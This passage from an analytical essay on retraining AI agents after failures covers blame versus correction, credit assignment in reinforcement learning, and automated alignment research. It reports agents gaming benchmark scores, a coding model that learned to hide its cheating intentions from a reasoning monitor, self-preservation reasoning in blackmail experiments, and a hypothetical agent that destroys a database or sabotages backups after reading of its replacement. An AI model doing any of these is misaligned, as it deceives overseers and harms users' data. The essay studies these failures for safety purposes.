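Daniel Dennett has defended a view in the same tradition. An old objection to such views is that punishing a dog for stealing lunch may also improve its behaviour, though few people think dogs are morally responsible. In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas (2013) proposes an "agency cultivation model" that avoids this objection. He thinks praise and blame are worthwhile because, over time, they make people better at recognising and acting on moral considerations, which a dog cannot do. Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame merely for having knowingly done wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism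 About Moral Responsibility* (2018), he would still ask wrongdoers to justify themselves, in order to protect others, reconcile the people involved and improve the wrongdoer's character.

### Is corrective training a form of blame?

Retraining can protect people at least as well as blame can. A standard objection to forward-looking theories of responsibility is that they could justify blaming an innocent person when that would do some good. Nobody has this worry when tests show that a model might harm someone and its developer retrains it before it has harmed anyone. This difference is a good reason to describe corrective training as repair rather than blame.

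Blame also gives people a reason that they can accept or dispute, whereas training changes a model's weights directly. Herbert Morris had a similar worry about treating punishment as rehabilitation, since a pill that made people averse to violence might work just as well. Smart imagines a case close to retraining. A mad scientist rewires a happy poet's brain to produce an equally happy engineer, who negligently designs a bridge that collapses and kills people. Smart's determinist would say that the engineer acted freely, because the design came from the engineer's own desires and character. Smart is less sure that ordinary people would hold the engineer responsible.

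On Vargas's view, what the training achieves should matter. Suppose the developer trains the erratic agent never to delete a volume. The database is safe, but the agent now refuses even when the owner asks it to delete something worthless. If the developer instead trains the agent to react to the notes as the steady agent does, the training improves something like the capacity that blame is supposed to cultivate. The developer can do either kind of training without thinking that the agent was at fault, so I would be reluctant to call even the second kind blame.

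### Which step should the training change?

Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, each finished run gets a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes only at the end, so developers have to work out how much each action contributed to it. This problem is called *credit assignment*.

The usual measure is the *advantage* of an action. This is the result to expect after taking the action, minus the average over everything the policy might have done in that state:

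$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the invented example, let a run score 1 if the database survives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score at any point is then the survival rate that the engineers found by resuming the run from there:

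| Point in the run | Expected score | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.93 | |
| After step 1, where the agent meets the credential error | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| After step 2, where it decides to use another credential | 0 | −0.80 |
| After step 3, where it calls the delete command | 0 | 0 |

The three credits add up to −0.93, the difference between what the engineers could expect at the start and what they got. The decision to use another credential receives most of it. The delete command gets no correction, because by then the agent was going to delete the database anyway.

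Many popular methods don't make these distinctions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, explains that whole-run methods give every token in a run the same credit. In the example, all three steps would get −0.93. Such methods are right on average, since the harmless runs that also met the error would get a little credit for it, but they need many runs for the mistakes in credit to cancel out. In one setup that Zhang mentions, coding agents took about 64 turns per task, so a single bad tool call could lower the credit of dozens of good ones.

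### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a similar problem with teams of agents that fight battles in the video game StarCraft. The whole team gets one reward, so a unit that plays badly may get credit for a victory. The paper's method, COMA, holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what one agent might have done. A second network, called a *critic*, predicts how each alternative would have turned out, so COMA doesn't need to replay the battle.

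Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to separate skill from luck. They describe a girl who plays football badly with children she has just met, but wins because her partner turns out to be excellent. Simple reinforcement learning would encourage all her mistakes. Their method adjusts the baseline (the average that an action has to beat) using information that became available only later, such as the partner's skill. Since a win was likely with that partner, her mistakes get almost no credit for it.

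The same adjustment could remove the −0.13 for step 1. Suppose a fault in an outside service causes the credential error in 35% of runs, and the agent never deletes the database without that fault. It deletes the database in a fifth of the runs with the fault, which gives 7% overall, as before. Once the baseline includes the fault, the expected score before step 1 is 0.80, so the step gets 0. The agent met the error through bad luck, so training should not change that step. But the baseline must not include anything the agent's action caused. If it included the agent's use of the other credential, step 2 would also get 0.

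*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests a newer method on a game of 100 steps. The first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where luck does. Without added noise in the rewards, several older methods did as well or better. With a lot of noise, the new method beat them all because it compares outcomes that share the same noise, which cancels out.

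### Running the alternatives

With language-model agents, developers can often run the alternatives instead of predicting them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3. They return to a point in a run, sample *n* alternative messages from the model, and continue each one to the end, usually several times. If *Q̂<sub>j</sub>* is the average result for alternative *j*, and each alternative gets the same number of continuations, its estimated advantage is

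$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

Suppose engineers sample four actions at step 2 of the invented run. Three ask for permission, which saves the database, and one uses the other credential. The bad action gets 0 − 1 = −1, and each of the others gets 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Over many groups of four, the bad action gets −0.80 on average, as in the table.

The method worked well in a team of two agents solving mathematics problems. With four continuations per message, its ranking of alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful reference ranking, while the correlation for a critic trained on the same runs was only 0.29. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. After training with C3, the team solved 82.8% of the problems in one test set, compared with 74.5% after training with a method that gives the whole run one score.

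C3 is less useful for a step that hardly affects the outcome. For the first message in a chain of ten agents, rankings of the alternatives from two halves of the data showed almost no agreement (0.01). C3 also needs a faithful replay. Zhang proves that without one, a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might use a second credential whenever a hidden fault is present, ask for permission otherwise, and always succeed. Its log could look the same whether using the credential was usually the better choice or usually the worse one.

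### When there is nothing to reinforce

The delete command's score of zero is awkward for a developer who wants an agent that doesn't delete databases. It means only that the command was no worse than what this agent would otherwise have done, which was to delete the database, not that the command was harmless. An older approach, *difference rewards*, compares an action with a fixed default. If the default is to ask the owner, and the owner refuses, the delete command gets 0 − 1 = −1. Zhang stresses that a different comparison defines a different quantity, so developers should state which one they used.

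Changing the comparison does not solve the problem, though. Mesnard and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement learning learns only about actions the agent took. If the agent never asks at step 3, there is no successful run to reinforce. Penalising the delete command moves probability to whatever else the model tends to do there, which may be the same deletion in slightly different words.

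The developer could train only step 2, so that the agent rarely reaches step 3. But a user might hand the agent a powerful credential, putting it in much the same position without the earlier bad decision. To change what the agent does there, somebody has to show it a better action. One option is a *demonstration*, in which a person writes the request for permission and training makes the agent more likely to make that request. Another is a pair of actions, one wrong and one corrected, like those Bonagiri and colleagues produce when they repair failed runs. Liu and Li describe a method that builds such pairs from the model's own alternatives by continuing each and comparing the results, but it works only if at least one alternative is better.

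A few demonstrations may be enough for reinforcement to start working. Suppose they raise the chance of asking at step 3 from practically zero to 5%. The expected score before that step is then 0.05, so asking has an advantage of 0.95, and ordinary reinforcement can make it more likely from there.

Rare failures cause the opposite difficulty, because the agent learns nothing from a group of samples that contains only good actions. At step 2, where the agent makes the bad decision 20% of the time, 41% of groups of four are like this. If it made that decision once in 10,000 times, nearly every group would be, and the engineers would do better to start from the recorded failure.

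### Different causes need different fixes

Credit assignment can identify the step to change, but the reason for the step determines how to change it. For the invented deletion, the engineers might consider four explanations:

| Possible explanation | A test for it | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thought the volume belonged to staging | Label the volume as live | Clearer tool results, and training to check before deleting |
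| An instruction made it hurry | Remove or reword the instruction | A better instruction |
| Nothing stood between a mistake and the loss | Add a confirmation step | Keep the step and restrict the credential |
| The agent wanted to do harm | Remove the suspected motive | Stop using the agent, retrain it, and look for the same motive in other tasks |

More than one explanation may be true. If a line about urgency causes most of the deletions, the company can remove the line today, while retraining takes longer and changes the agent for every customer. But if thousands of customers write similar lines, the developer has a good reason to train the agent to stay careful under pressure.

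The edit that removes a failure in a test is not always the right remedy. In the CHIVE experiments, renaming two of a function's inputs nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake about the function's range, but nobody can rename every badly named function, so the model has to change. By contrast, clearer instructions were nearly enough to stop DeepSeek R1's deliberate failures in arithmetic, so a developer who had trained against a supposed wish to avoid "unlearning" might have been trying to fix the wrong problem.

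Sometimes no change to the agent's action will help. Bonagiri and colleagues repaired only 21.9% of failed runs on a set of hard web-search questions, because in many of those runs the search had never found the necessary information. Such an agent needs a better search tool. Similarly, if the cloud service doesn't show what a volume contains, training the agent to check will help little.

A harmful motive is the hardest case, because an agent can act on it in many ways. Suppose the agent deletes the database mostly when it has read an email about its own replacement. If the developer trains only against deletions, the agent may sabotage the backups instead. The developer would need to include the email in quite different tasks and check what the agent does.

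### Fixing the test instead of the problem

Any fix may work only in the scenario used for training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide some of the best recent evidence on this. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, power seeking and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and checking its scores on three to five benchmarks.

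The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A replayed incident is a single benchmark, so before retraining the coding agent, the developer should build variants with other services, other wordings and other irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, and keep some of them out of training.

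The rules forbade the agents to train the model to imitate a stronger one, and they did not need to. About three quarters of their methods trained the model on text it had generated itself. Developers could do the same with the coding agent by adding the note that there is no other copy, collecting runs in which the agent stops, and training it to behave that way without the note. The risk is that the agent learns to stop when there is no reason to.

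Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Picking a winner this way can mislead any developer. Suppose 150 retrained versions of the coding agent all still delete the database in 1.5% of runs. With 200 test runs each, about seven would show no deletions. The engineers should test the winner again on new runs before they believe its score.

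Fixing one failure can also make another worse. For example, training a model to answer consistently can entrench its bad tendencies. So when Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, they had Sonnet address all ten failures together. They rejected any solution that made Opus refuse more harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

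These results cover only failures that people already knew how to measure, because a failure that has not yet appeared has no benchmark. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes experiments on them slow. The study also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a coding agent, for example, later training that rewards finishing jobs quickly could undo them.

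### Training on the written reasoning

Training on an agent's plan as well as its actions can teach the agent to hide what it intends to do. If the developer penalises the sentence "I will use the other key", the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the key alone or by using it without saying so. OpenAI researchers reported the second result in 2025. They penalised a coding model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on tests, and under strong training pressure it learned to hide the intention while it went on cheating.

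Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove a cause of its behavior. In the blackmail experiments, the self-preservation sentences had little effect on what the models did, so training against them could make the reasoning look better and leave blackmail as common as before.

The developer would also lose evidence that is often useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a monitor read the automated researchers' runs, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent trained never to write about this motive might still resubmit, and it would be harder for the monitor to tell whether the agent was cheating or honestly replicating its result.

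A safer policy is to base the reward only on what the agent does to the credential and the database, and not on its reasoning. This protection is incomplete because the same weights produce the reasoning and the actions, so training one can change the other. The engineers can check for that by repeating the intervention tests after retraining. If removing the line about urgency still changes how often the agent takes the credential, but its plans no longer mention urgency, the training has made the plans less informative.
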